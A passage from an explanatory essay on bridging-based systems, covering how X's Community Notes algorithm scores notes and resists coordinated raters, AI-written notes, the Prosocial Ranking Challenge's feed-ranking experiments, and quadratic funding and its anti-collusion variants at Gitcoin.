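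These intercepts aren't directly comparable with X's threshold, because in practice the global mean and the raters' leniency account for part of every rating. If those two terms added up to 0.15, note A would score 0.35 and stay hidden, while note B would score 0.45 and appear.

Selvam and colleagues describe the calculation as fitting a line through points on a graph. Each rater is a point, with her factor on the horizontal axis and her rating on the vertical one. The slope of the line is the note's factor, and its height where the rater's factor is zero is the note's intercept.

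When only one side has rated a note, the ratings don't determine its intercept and factor. If all the raters have a factor of 1 and 90% of them find the note helpful, the note's intercept and factor must add up to 0.9, but many pairs of numbers do. The real algorithm chooses a pair using regularisation, a penalty for large numbers. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors, so the algorithm attributes most of the approval to viewpoint. In this case, the note's factor is five times its intercept, which is only about 0.15, so the note stays hidden.

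X adds several checks to this core. In the 2022 version, the algorithm ran once, excluded raters whose early ratings had agreed with the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and ran again. This and a similar filter on authors removed about half of the raters. A note now also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the line.

One advantage of the design is that outsiders can check it, because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm, and 99.7% of its results matched X's. No one outside YouTube can check its satisfaction model this way.

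*Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses a single dimension to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as its data grow. Until then, a note that pleases both ends of the main political divide can pass even if it offends a smaller group whose views that dimension doesn't capture. Adding dimensions is also risky, because the algorithm might start to reward agreement between people who differ only in their sense of humor.

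### What notes do to a post

Before Twitter adopted the algorithm, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed ordinary users, showing them misleading tweets with or without a note. Notes chosen by the 84% vote made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the new method. People also found the new method's notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. Twitter used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the new method's result may be partly luck. A second survey, limited to notes that the chosen algorithm had scored highly, found a 26% reduction in agreement. In a randomised test on the live site, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the tweets.

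Slaughter and colleagues (2025, PNAS) measured how notes affect a post's spread. They tracked about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note, and compared each post that received one with other posts that had been spreading in a similar way. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44%. Over the whole life of the post, reposts were only about 12% lower and likes 13% lower.

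The difference comes from delay. If a note cuts later reposts by 46% but a post's total reposts by only 12%, then very roughly three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note arrived. Delay may also explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no effect when it compared engagement before and after Twitter expanded the feature. A note can influence the people who see it and still do little to reduce the total spread of false claims. X has been working on one remedy, notifying people who engaged with a post before its note appeared, according to *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* (Mehrotra, 2026).

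### Most notes never appear

By January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues report that 7.9% were classed as helpful, 4.0% as unhelpful, and 88.1% were still undecided. Yet about 60% of individual ratings were favourable. The share of undecided notes has hardly changed in three years and was still 88% in October 2026, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*.

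Many of these notes are not shown because too few people rate them. A note effectively needs ten ratings to be shown, and 54% of the undecided ones have fewer, as X's staff report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The rest have enough ratings but not enough agreement.

Raters sometimes disagree about notes that are accurate. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The claim began when an influencer took a screenshot of the Associated Press website while the agency was updating its totals. The agency, the state's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed.

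Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, found the same weakness in simulations, where the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of helpful notes. We can't tell from the simulations how often this happens on X, because the result depends on how biased the simulated raters are. But the algorithm's designers chose to err in this direction because they considered displaying a bad note worse than missing a good one.

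### Coordinated rating

The algorithm resists a crowd from one side, but a group can still do harm by voting notes down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, whose owner posted an unsupported story about Jacqueline Kennedy. A note refuting the story reached helpful status in about three hours. The owner asked subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day it lost that status. The journal's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. They can't be sure that the appeal caused the change, since notes also lose their status through ordinary disagreement.

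In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated raters suppressed every note they targeted once they made up about 20% of all raters, while other notes were unaffected. Reaching that share across all of X would take a very large conspiracy, though a smaller group might be enough in a language or country with few contributors.

A subtler method is to fake agreement between opposing groups. The algorithm estimates a rater's viewpoint only from her past ratings, so a group could make its accounts look politically varied and then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues tested the core algorithm on historical data, without X's other safeguards, and found that fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. Four of the seven researchers worked on Community Notes, and X introduced a defence before they published.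 X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the original score. As with random surveys, an organised group can't choose when the platform will ask for its ratings.

### Notes written by AI

X created Community Notes partly so that users, rather than the company, would decide which posts deserve correction. Since September 2025, it has let people connect AI systems that propose notes, while human volunteers still do all the rating. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day has grown by 86%. One AI system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. According to DiResta, X itself runs this system through six accounts, and their share had reached 55% by September.

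DiResta suspects that X's accounts have an unfair advantage because X can use its own models and data for free, while outsiders have to pay. Miller and colleagues reply in effect that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as everyone else, which can be true even if DiResta is right. About 9% of X's AI notes earn helpful status, similar to the rate for other leading bots, so their dominance seems to come more from volume than from better writing.

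These systems respond to the incentive that Ovadya described. An AI writer with a net success rate of 10% can submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% can submit up to 500. The Community Writer includes a model trained on past notes to produce the kind that raters find helpful. Other models discard drafts that seem likely to fail, and a further model deletes submitted notes that get poor early ratings. In four weeks, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were shown.

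An author can also raise her success rate by avoiding hard cases. The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and largely ignores the rest. In the largest stream of candidate posts, this filter removed 83%, including about a quarter of those where human volunteers had gotten a note shown. Some of the removed posts were probably just obscure, since the filter also considers how many people will see a post. But a claim like the one about Pratt, where raters are unlikely to agree, is a poor use of a limited quota even if the correction is well supported. Miller and colleagues find that human notes often do well on fast-moving subjects and those that need nuance, so volunteers still cover some of what the AI system leaves out.

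### Adoption by other companies

TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems. Meta went furthest, replacing its professional fact-checking programme for American users with notes in 2025. Meta's *Community Notes* page states the same rule as X's, that people who have disagreed about past notes must agree that a new one is helpful.

The 2026 midterms were the first U.S. national election since that change. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that the notes corrected politicians, but that the amateur contributors behaved differently from professional fact-checkers.

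Community Notes also depend on the professional fact-checkers they are replacing. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) found that notes on well-documented false claims draw heavily on fact-checking sites. DiResta's AI writer often can't open the websites of local election offices, which block automated visitors, so it waits for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. If platforms stop paying for fact-checking, volunteers will have less to cite.

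### Agreement, truth and endorsement

A note's intercept measures agreement between groups, which is only indirect evidence of truth. Both sides can believe the same false thing, and a correction can be accurate while only one side accepts it. The second problem seems much more common in practice. Allen and colleagues found in 2024 that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, which suggests that notes that pass the filter are usually right. The Pratt case shows the drawback of such a strict filter, and the subjects on which opponents refuse to agree are often those where a false claim can do the most harm.

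The intercept also doesn't measure what raters endorse for themselves. They judge whether a note helps readers in general, not whether they want more corrections in their own feeds or are glad to have spent an hour on X. The notes do address false beliefs, and the fall in reposts suggests that many people would rather not share a story once they know what is wrong with it. The notes also limit an externality, the harm to people whom the story misrepresents. But they don't address impulse, so an accurate, good-natured feed that passed every test of bridging could still keep users up later than they intended.

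The incentive for authors is also weaker than the one Ovadya proposed, because X applies bridging to the notes and not to the posts themselves. The author of a divisive post can still gain reach from it, at least until a note appears. In October 2023 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that posts corrected by a note would no longer earn their authors a share of advertising revenue. Authors lose that revenue only in the minority of cases where a note passes, often after most people have seen the post.

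Volunteers write and rate the notes without pay, and Miller and colleagues treat their attention as the scarce resource that the system must use sparingly. Outsiders who run AI note writers also pay their own costs, and DiResta complains of "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". A volunteer whose note wins over both sides earns only a better standing in the program, whereas quadratic funding gives projects money for broad support.

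## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a six-month test of alternative feeds

X uses agreement between opponents to choose Community Notes, but not to rank posts. A team led by Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, tested similar ideas on whole feeds from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the American presidential election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares five algorithms with the ordinary feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X.

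The researchers used a browser extension, so they didn't need the companies' permission. Whenever a participant opened one of the three sites, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, replace or add posts before the page appeared. The server returned the control group's posts unchanged, so that everyone waited equally long. More than 250,000 people started the screening questionnaire, but only 9,386 joined and kept the extension for at least a week. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* put the project's cost at almost a million dollars.

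### How each algorithm chose posts

Academic judges picked three of the algorithms from a competition. The researchers added two more, built on software from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates the tone of a text.

*Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by their average rating for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same average but subtracted two penalties:

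Score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and talk of "us against them", and "toxicity" covers insults, threats and the like. Suppose a nurse's account of a hard week rates 0.5 for bridging and 0.1 for both persuasion and toxicity, and a heartfelt rant about immigrants rates 0.6 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. Uprank Bridging would rank the rant first. With the penalties, the nurse's post scores 0.40 and the rant 0.10.

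Both algorithms use software to recognise the kind of writing that opponents might approve of, without checking whether opponents actually approve of a post. Such software can make mistakes. For example, the team had to drop a rating for nuance because it mostly reflected how long a comment was.

*Diverse Approval* comes closest to the rule behind Community Notes. It replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model expected both sides to find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". The model predicted how an average Republican and an average Democrat would each rate a post from 1 to 5, and the post needed at least a 3 from both. Community Notes uses real ratings from both sides, whereas *Diverse Approval* used the model's predictions, which the researchers did not systematically validate.

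*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradicted expectations, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also looked for posts in which a source the user normally agreed with made a point she probably didn't agree with. *Add News* kept every existing post and added stories from 95 reputable outlets, up to 15% of the feed, on subjects the user already saw.

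### Small effects on polarization

Most of the algorithms were meant to reduce affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. Stray and colleagues asked participants to rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and say how comfortable they were having friends in each party. They combined the answers into an index.

Across all five algorithms, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 51 times in 100, compared with 50 if the algorithms had no effect. On the warmth scale, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.5. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the change undid roughly two and a half years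 of growth. The comparison is fair, but the effect looks large partly because polarization rises so slowly.

About half of the improvement in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is less desirable than feeling warmer towards opponents. Participants also came to trust people in general slightly more. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for opponents, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

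An effect this small could be a fluke. The change in the index passes the usual test of significance, but the 1.5 degrees alone does not quite pass it, and the researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, which gives chance more opportunities. In favour of the result, all five estimates point the same way:

| Algorithm | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
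| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −18 | +9 | −11 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −22† | +29† | −13† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −27† | +21† | −9 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −23† | +11 | −2 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +4 | −30† | +1 |

The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations, and the last three are in seconds of use per day. A dagger marks an effect that would appear less than 5% of the time by chance alone.

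Only two algorithms, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", significantly reduced polarization on their own. The experiment was too small to show that they worked better than the others, so the table does not rank the algorithms. Still, the algorithm most like Community Notes has the weakest estimate, and one of the two that succeeded, Add News, simply added decent journalism to the feed.

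### A feed that is better for other people

Participants also said whether, in the past two weeks, each site had given them a meaningful connection with someone, taught them something useful, affected them badly or shown them content that was bad for the world. Their answers worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations overall. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Both filled part of the feed with posts from accounts users did not follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts they may have valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which announced the results, adds that the team had no real chance to test the algorithms on users first, and that news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer".

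Add News therefore has one of the two best results for polarization and the worst for reported experience. A platform that ranked posts by users' satisfaction would probably reject it, because when a user becomes a little less hostile to her neighbours' politics, her neighbours gain at least as much as she does, and she has no particular reason to credit her feed. The simulated feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' own wishes had the opposite problem, because people kept the attacks on their opponents.

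People might still endorse such a feed on reflection. The survey covered participants' experience over the past two weeks, not whether they would keep the feed if they knew its purpose. Some might accept a slightly duller feed because they think it benefits society. Others would object to any company trying to change their feelings about a political party, and the benefit to society is open to dispute. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between affective polarization and support for political violence. That support did not change in this experiment.

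### Whether bridging costs a platform money

Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging can help society "without necessarily conflicting with the engagement-driven business model of social media". In the pooled results, people spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

Participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in their browsers, so even a change of seconds was a sizable share of their time there. Time spent fell by about 11% on Reddit and rose by about 11% on X. It fell by about 6.5% on Facebook, a loss that a company dependent on advertising would take very seriously.

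The pooled figures for time also seem to reflect only two of the five algorithms, because they are nearly identical to the paper's separate estimate for the two Jigsaw algorithms combined. The other three algorithms started about a month later, and they may not have influenced the result because the statistical model matches people by start date. A simple average of all five estimates for X gives a gain of 8 seconds a day instead of 19, because Diverse Approval cut time on X by 30 seconds a day, or about a sixth.

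Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic best supports the claim. It reduced polarization, did not measurably worsen people's experience, and left total time across the three sites about the same. But no company earns money from that total. Meta would lose time on Facebook and would not benefit from the increase on X.

The researchers say they don't know why X differed. They suggest that Facebook's feed is already well tuned to hold people's attention, so almost any change reduces the time they spend on it, while X's is not. If that is right, X could raise its usage in many ways, some of them bad for society, and the experiment gives it no commercial reason to prefer bridging. The results do undermine the assumption that a less divisive feed always reduces the attention a platform gets. On Facebook it apparently did, as it had in the company's own test in 2020.

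### Ten days on X and three months with Meta

The browser extension built on an earlier experiment on X alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) first described that experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and the journal Science published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers recruited 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024 and used a language model to check every political post in their feeds for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

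After three days with the normal feed, some participants spent a week with the extension pushing these posts far down, which cut the number they saw by 91%. Others saw about 11 extra ones a day for a week. Each group had its own control group. People who saw fewer polarizing posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. These opposite effects make it hard to attribute the result to something incidental about the extension. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

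The 2.1-degree gain in warmth that Piccardi and colleagues found could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and nobody measured whether it lasted beyond the day after the experiment. Stray and colleagues treat their 1.5 degrees as similar, but they measured the change in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, while Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards opponents. If half of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, the comparable figure would be 0.75 degrees.

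Users fared better emotionally in the short experiment. In surveys placed in their feeds, those who saw fewer polarizing posts rated their anger 5 points lower and their sadness almost 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, although these differences had gone by the final survey. People may welcome the removal of hostile posts more than the addition of worthy ones. Piccardi and colleagues first reported no significant change in engagement, but according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people who saw fewer polarizing posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the longer experiment, by contrast, time on X increased.

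Meta had worked with academics on a much larger set of experiments around the 2020 election. They changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds by showing posts in chronological order, limiting reshared posts, reducing posts from like-minded sources or removing political advertising. None of these changes detectably affected polarization. Stray and colleagues mention a more recent experiment that switched people on X between the algorithmic and chronological feeds, and this also did not change affective polarization.

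The results most likely differ because these experiments changed the feed without selecting for tone. A chronological feed still contains every insult posted by the accounts a user follows, and posts from the other side may be the ones that annoy her. Also, Meta's researchers could test only changes the company had approved. But the contrast shouldn't be overstated, since many large experiments would miss an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations.

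### Pushing controversial subjects out of sight

A feed could become calmer by dropping every topic people disagree about. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues looked for this effect in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using data on 70 million links shared on Facebook. They found that a simple form of bridging raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking but could also push down links about controversial topics.

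Suppose each link's score is its approval rate among whichever side likes it less. A soup recipe that 70% of each side approves of scores 70. A careful article on abortion gets 45% approval from one side and 40% from the other, so it scores 40. An angry one gets 80% and 10%, so it scores 10. The careful article ranks above the angry one, as it should, but below every decent recipe. If there are enough recipes, no one sees either article, and the careful writer gains nothing by being fair.

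Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account. One way would be to compare each link with others on the same topic. If articles on abortion score 15 on average and recipes score 65, the careful article is 25 points above its average and the recipe only 5 above, so the article now ranks first. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a topic and how much of the feed each one deserves, because bridging doesn't determine either.

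Two of the algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Diverse Approval and Challenging Stereotypes, replaced political posts mainly with other political posts. Diverse Approval also added public-affairs posts to feeds in which they made up less than 15% of posts. These rules kept politics as a whole from disappearing, though a post about road repairs could still replace one about abortion. The Jigsaw algorithms had no such safeguard, and one of them also penalised moral outrage, which is sometimes the right response to an injustice. This lends some support to Clyde's earlier worry that ranking for less division could harm democracy.

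### What the extension could not reach

Participants saw the altered feeds only in a desktop browser. The researchers chose people for whom at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer, but participants' phones still showed the usual posts, which probably weakened the effects. The algorithms that added posts did not start running on Facebook until 21 October 2024, about a week before the pre-election survey began.

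Only 53% of participants completed at least one of the two later surveys, and 40% completed the last one. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so dropout probably didn't cause the differences between groups. But those who tolerated the extension for months may have been unusually patient, and patient people might react differently to a political feed. The sample also leaned Democratic (62%).

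The largest gap in the experiment is that it could not test whether bridging changes what authors write, as Ovadya hoped it would. Authors have no reason to write differently when only a few thousand strangers have installed an extension. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, because authors would respond to it and because less polarized people share less polarizing material. They may be right, but authors might also learn to open attacks with touching personal stories, which the Jigsaw software rewards, and that could shrink the effect.

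Testing this would require a live platform. *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered trial on a Bluesky news feed with about 9,000 expected users. The trial divides them into nine groups, and each group's reactions help determine what that group sees next. It compares ways of counting reactions and doesn't test bridging, but the same method could show how a bridging feed develops once its users' behaviour influences it.

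The team behind the challenge plans further papers on the individual algorithms. When it announced the results, it had not yet analysed the text of the 196 million posts and comments it collected. Adoption by platforms has been limited. Facebook has used approval from different groups to help rank comments, and a 2023 article for Nieman Lab reported that both Facebook and X had used the core idea, though not in their main feeds. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, free software that would let people on Bluesky and related apps subscribe to feeds of this kind or design their own.

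Subscribing would at least show that someone wants such a feed enough to choose it, which the experiment could not show. But few people use the feed controls they already have, and the people who seek out a less hostile feed are probably not the ones whose hostility does the most harm.

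## Quadratic funding and the Gitcoin grants

Free software like GreenEarth is hard to fund. If it makes Bluesky more civil, people who gave its developers nothing will benefit as much as those who donated, so each user has a reason to let others pay. Economists call this free riding, and they call things like GreenEarth public goods. Donating to them has an externality, but one that benefits other people. A donor might gain five cents from each dollar she gives while strangers gain five dollars in total, so she will keep the dollar if she considers only her own gain.

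Quadratic funding is a matching rule meant to correct this. Members of the public give to projects they like, and a sponsor tops up each project by an amount that depends on how many people gave as well as how much they gave. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed the rule for sponsors who want to support public goods but don't know which ones people value. Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, Zoë Hitzig was then at Harvard, and Glen Weyl is an economist at Microsoft Research.

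### The rule

A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the project gets the square of that sum, $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100. Donors give $100 in both cases, but the sponsor adds $9,900 to the crowd's gifts and nothing to the lone donor's. A project that only one person will pay for is therefore funded like an ordinary private purchase.

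Multiplying out the square shows that the sponsor adds 2√(c₁c₂) for every pair of givers, where c₁ and c₂ are their gifts. If a hundred people give $1 each, they form 4,950 pairs, and the sponsor adds $2 for each pair, or $9,900 in total. Most later attempts to protect the rule from cheats change how much the sponsor adds for each pair.

### Why it works in theory

In 1954 Paul Samuelson worked out how much a society should spend on a public good. It should keep spending until the last dollar brings benefits that add up to $1 across everyone.

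Quadratic funding meets this condition if each giver pursues her own interest. Call the sum of the square roots S, so that F = S². If a person who has given c adds a little more, calculus shows that funding rises by S/√c for each extra dollar. With 100 people giving $1 each, that is $100 of funding per extra dollar. She goes on giving until her own benefit from the extra funding just equals what it costs her:

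(her benefit from one more dollar of funding) × S/√c = 1

Rearranging shows that her benefit from one more dollar of funding equals √c/S, her share of the summed square roots. Everyone's shares add up to 1, so their benefits do too, which is Samuelson's condition.

Suppose 100 neighbours want a playground, and each would get 2√F dollars of benefit from it if it received F dollars of funding. Without a match they raise $1 in total, because once the playground has a dollar, another is worth less than a dollar to any single neighbour. The ideal amount is $10,000. Under quadratic funding each neighbour gives $1, the playground receives $10,000, and each neighbour gets $200 of benefit. If the sponsor were a town that recovered its $9,900 match by taxing each neighbour $99, each would still come out $100 ahead.

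Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that people who foresaw such a tax would give less. In this example, they would each give about 25 cents, and the playground would get roughly $2,500. The problem doesn't arise if a philanthropist provides the money, as long as the givers don't care how much the philanthropist spends.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that people know what a project is worth to them and can adjust their gifts as others give. It also assumes that each person has one account and makes no side deals. Benefits are measured in dollars, so someone with more money to give has more say. Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already distributed basic resources fairly.

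Quadratic funding also assumes that people are selfish. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that it overspends when givers care about one another. If each neighbour valued a dollar of benefit to any other neighbour at two cents, each would give about $9, and the playground would receive almost $89,000 for benefits worth about $60,000. Real people don't calculate like this, but the direction of the error is plausible. The rule corrects for selfishness that a close-knit group doesn't have, so such a group can draw more money than its project should get.

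No sponsor can promise to pay any match that the formula produces, either. Buterin and colleagues suggest paying a fraction α of the full amount, and passing on the rest of the gifts unmatched:

F = α(√c₁ + … + √cₙ)² + (1−α)(c₁ + … + cₙ)

With α at 0.1, each neighbour would give about 11 cents and the playground would get about $119, which is much better than $1 but far less than $10,000. Buterin and colleagues show that large groups' projects all fall short of the ideal condition by about the same factor, 1/α, so the division of money between projects stays roughly right even when the total is too small.

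Gitcoin, the platform that has used the rule most, fixes the total subsidy for each round. After the round closes, it works out the full subsidy for each project and pays whatever fraction fits the pool, so the projects compete for the same money. Suppose the pool is $1,080. A chat app has 100 gifts of $1, for a full subsidy of $9,900, and a security library has 10 gifts of $10, for a full subsidy of $900. They get $990 and $90. If the app's developers run a campaign and find another 100 people to give $1 each, the app gets $1,056 and the library gets $24. The library's match falls by almost three-quarters even though its supporters value it as much as before. Most Gitcoin rounds limit the share of the pool that one project can take.

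### One person with a hundred accounts

The easiest way to cheat is to pose as many donors. If a man sets up a project, opens 100 accounts and donates $1 to it from each, he gets $10,000 for his $100 under the full formula. With α at 0.1 he still gets $1,090, a profit of $990.

Buterin and colleagues say that such a fraud needs at least 1/α accounts, or ten here, to be profitable. But their calculation leaves out the unmatched part of the formula, which returns most of the cheat's own money. Including that part shows that two accounts are enough. A smaller match reduces the fraud's profit but never eliminates it.

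Real people can also agree to fund one another. Suppose 100 of them each put $1,000 into a sham project and split the proceeds. With α at 0.1, everyone receives $10,900. A member who secretly gives nothing still receives $10,692, so cheating the cartel leaves her $792 better off. Buterin and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since a cartel has to monitor its members to survive. But this doesn't help against fake accounts, which never defect, and it probably doesn't help against close friends.

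### Identity checks, pairs and groups

Identity checks make each fake account more expensive. If a convincing fake costs $10, the man with 100 accounts would spend $1,000 to make $990, so the scheme would lose money. But if he put $10 through each account instead of $1, he would make $9,900 before paying for the fakes. Checks therefore work best alongside a rule that limits what a suspicious set of accounts can earn. They also don't stop real people from taking bribes.

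In 2019 Buterin proposed limiting what any pair of givers can attract. The more two accounts support the same projects, the smaller the fraction of their subsidy the sponsor pays:

fraction = M/(M + total of √(c₁c₂) over all the projects they both support)

M is a constant that the sponsor chooses. If M is $5, two strangers who have only one project in common and each give it $1 keep 83% of their subsidy, while two accounts that each give $1 to the same 45 projects keep 10%. A pair's subsidy stays below a fixed limit however many projects the pair supports, but a cheat can still create more pairs by opening more accounts.

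A later approach looks at groups. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, summarise a paper on making the rule resist collusion by taking account of social ties, and Gitcoin introduced a version late that year. It adds up the gifts within each group and pays a subsidy only for pairs of groups, leaving out anyone who belongs to both. If 100 people who each give $1 fall into separate groups of equal size, the full subsidy is as follows:

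| How the 100 givers divide | Subsidy |
|---|---|
| One group of 100 | $0 |
| Two groups of 50 | $100 |
| Ten groups of 10 | $900 |
| A hundred strangers | $9,900 |

This form of quadratic funding rewards agreement between groups, much as Community Notes does, but it is hard to know who belongs to which group. Gitcoin had little data on its donors, so it treated each project's donors as a group and measured a person's membership by the share of her donations that went to that project. Under that definition, someone who gives to only one project adds nothing to its match, and a hundred fake accounts that all support the same short list of projects add nothing on their own.

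An honest crowd with similar tastes can look just like those accounts. Someone who ran Gitcoin rounds told Miller and colleagues that donors who independently reach the same conclusion about a good project "start getting penalized". A cheat could presumably also have each of his accounts donate to a different mix of other projects, just as fake raters on X could pretend to have varied politics.

Gitcoin has also tried a voting system that keeps each person's choices secret. A briber can't check whether someone voted as agreed, so he has less reason to pay.

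### What happened at Gitcoin

Soon after Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed quadratic funding, Gitcoin started using it, mostly to pay for open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free. Software foundations, charities and companies supply the matching money. Gitcoin (2026) reports that its grants program has distributed over $60 million.

The group discount quickly became the norm. Between late 2023 and 2025, Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds that gave out about $4.5 million. In 32 of them, which gave out about $4 million, the organisers chose the discount or a blend of it and the original formula.

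Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six complained that the original formula favoured the most popular projects. One said that donors pick projects they know or have a connection to, and that some teams were better at marketing than at building. All eight thought that the new formula divided the money better, but four worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because campaigning for more donors no longer raised a project's funding as reliably.

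The researchers interviewed only eight insiders, and they had designed the formula they were asking about. But Weyl is one of the inventors of quadratic funding, so his agreement that the original formula had serious problems carries some weight. The researchers also simulated 25 people in five groups, and the new formula brought funding closer to the best possible level than the old one did. Neither the interviews nor the simulation can show whether the money went to software that people later found more useful.

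It is also unclear how much fraud there was. One manager said the discount helped with projects "grouping in votes from single sources", and another said that organisers now tell applicants not to bother gaming the system. Miller and colleagues give no rate of fraud, and any rate would depend on how one distinguished colluding groups from groups of enthusiastic supporters.

The last large round, in October 2025, shows how few people can direct the matching funds. Gitcoin reports that the two main quadratic rounds had $300,000 in matching funds for 78 projects. About 1,286 people gave $36,657, so each dollar they gave directed about eight dollars of the sponsors' money. The previous round raised $95,278 in donations, but it included 235 projects, and the average project received slightly more in donations in October.

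In the larger of the two rounds, which had $200,000 for developer tools, ten projects reached the $10,000 limit per project and so received half the pool. Human Passport, an identity checker that grew out of Gitcoin's own, had the most donors, at 604, so the limit kept its match to at most about $17 per donor. EthStaker, which supports people who help run the Ethereum network, received $766 per donor, so it can have had at most 13 donors. Larger gifts or the group discount could explain the difference, but either way the match was no longer a simple measure of how many people liked a project.

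By then Gitcoin had lost confidence in quadratic funding as its only method. The October rounds were part of a program of about $1.8 million that used six methods, including prediction markets and payments for work already done. For developer tools, Gitcoin put $350,000 into a method in which 50 evaluators helped compare 98 software projects, and $200,000 into quadratic funding. Gitcoin found in its later reviews that donors favoured analytics and other visible tools, and that quadratic funding alone was not enough to reach the less visible software underneath. This is a serious weakness in a method for funding open-source software, because other software often depends on code that few users have heard of.

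In *Q1 2026 Budget Report*, Gitcoin's chief of staff, MathildaDV (2026), announced the end of the Gitcoin Grants in their old form. Gitcoin had already closed its software unit in 2025 because, it said, the unit's expenses had exceeded its revenue for some time (Gitcoin, 2025). MathildaDV's proposed replacement for the grants, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, called for selected applicants, explicit criteria and payment by milestone, which would give experts much of the say that donors used to have.

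By the summer Gitcoin had replaced that plan with one to fund local projects such as mutual aid and physical meeting places, according to the *Q2 2026 Budget Report* (MathildaDV, 2026). It still had about $10.2 million in its matching pool on 23 July 2026. In its budget request for the second half of the year, Gitcoin (2026) said it would keep offering quadratic funding, but to people outside the cryptocurrency world.

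### Trials elsewhere
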